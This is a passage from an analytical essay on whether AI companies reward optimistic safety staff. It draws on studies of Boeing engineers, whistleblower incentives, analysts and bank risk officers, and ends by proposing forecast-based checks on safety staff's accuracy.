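Interviews can't establish how common these things were, and the panel did not measure whether they made any aircraft less safe. SPEEA (2024), the union that represents Boeing's engineers, says two certification engineers resisted heavy pressure from Boeing and then got performance reviews that damaged their careers. SPEEA also complained that Boeing would not show it a report on the matter that the company had given to the FAA. This is one side of a dispute, much like the accounts of the researchers OpenAI fired. Boeing said in reply to the expert panel that it had taken important steps but had "more work to do" (Fortune, 2024). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations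 in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### Making it cheaper or more profitable to speak up

A company might also behave better if its employees are more willing to report it. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), Jaron Wilde studied companies whose employees had complained to the US government that they were punished for reporting financial wrongdoing. Compared with similar companies that had faced no such complaint, these companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax after the complaints, and the change lasted at least two years.

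Employees are most likely to complain when a company is behaving at its worst, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Some may also have come because the complaint alerted regulators and auditors. Even so, the study suggests that one employee who speaks up can affect a company's conduct after the company has allegedly retaliated.

America's False Claims Act lets someone who knows of fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that stronger financial incentives were associated with more lawsuits and longer Justice Department investigations. The department also joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted weak complaints, those shares should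 have fallen. Some of these results might also come from the government pursuing fraud harder, so it is difficult to credit the rewards alone.

Rewards like these would be hard to copy in AI. They come out of money that a court or agency recovers from a company that broke the law, and many of the dangers that worry safety staff break no law. The sums might also be too small to matter. A 30% share of a $1 million fine is $300,000, which is less than the annual base salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. Protection from retaliation is easier to copy, because it doesn't depend on recovering money.

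### What is different about AI companies

The other industries have something that AI safety mostly lacks, which is a reasonably clear way to find out who was right:

| People | What counts as failure | When it becomes known | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock analysts | A wrong forecast | Usually within a year | Investors, who see the actual earnings |
| Auditors and executives | False accounts or fraud | Often years later, sometimes never | Outside auditors and securities regulators |
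| Bank risk managers | Very large losses | In the next crisis | Bank supervisors |
| Boeing's certification staff | An unsafe aircraft | In testing, in service or after a crash | The FAA |
| AI safety staff | A model that causes or enables serious harm | Rarely, and perhaps too late | Assessors whom the company admits, and officials enforcing new laws |

Brokerages rewarded optimism even though anyone could compare the forecasts with actual earnings. Analysts could also advance by being accurate. AI safety staff are often closer to the employees in Prendergast's model, whose estimates nobody can check against the truth.

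Suppose one evaluator thinks each launch carries a 10% risk of disaster, another thinks 2%, and an executive initially considers them equally likely to be right. Ten launches then pass without a disaster. The chance of this is 35% if the pessimist is right and 82% if the optimist is right, so the executive should now be only about 70% confident in the optimist. Ten launches might take several years, and the pessimist will probably have gained a reputation for false alarms long before then.

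The size of the effects in these studies therefore doesn't carry over to AI companies, and there is no reason to expect optimism to make a safety researcher 90% more likely to be promoted. The direction probably does carry over, because it came from an employer's interest in good news, and an AI company has the same interest before a launch. The weaker feedback could well make the effect larger. It could also be smaller, because many safety researchers joined for the mission and can easily find work elsewhere, which was less true of a Boeing engineer with decades of experience certifying the company's aircraft.

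Banks also had more self-interest in listening to their risk officers than AI companies have in listening to their safety staff. When a risk officer failed, the bank's shareholders lost money, even if taxpayers later paid for some of the damage. An AI company would bear a much smaller share of the damage from a catastrophe, so if it pursued only its own interests, it would give its safety staff less power than a bank gives its risk officer. We can't assume that competition will correct this.

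Boeing is the closest parallel to an AI company, because its certification staff judge the safety of their employer's product before it reaches the public. They have a regulator's backing and a legal standard to apply, yet almost a quarter of those who answered a 2022 survey worried about retaliation. AI safety staff have much weaker outside support, so they probably don't worry much less. But Boeing managers have a strong reason to pressure an engineer who refuses to approve a design, because the refusal can delay an aircraft. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise, so executives can ignore its warnings and have less need to suppress them.

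A study like Khanna's may never be possible for AI companies. Fraud affected about 5% of the company-years in that study (a company-year is one company observed for one year). Six AI companies observed for ten years would provide 60 company-years, and at the same rate about three would involve a serious failure. That is too few for any statistical method to detect a 20% increase.

Researchers could learn more from outcomes that are smaller and more frequent than disasters. Before each launch, safety staff could forecast results that will be known within weeks, such as whether outsiders will break the model's safeguards in the first month or how many serious alarms its monitoring will raise. After a few hundred forecasts, a company could rank its safety staff by accuracy and check, as Hong and Kubik did for analysts, whether it promotes optimists faster than equally accurate pessimists. Skill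 at forecasting broken safeguards might not carry over to catastrophes. But executives could decide whom to trust based on whose warnings had been right rather than who had helped with the last launch.
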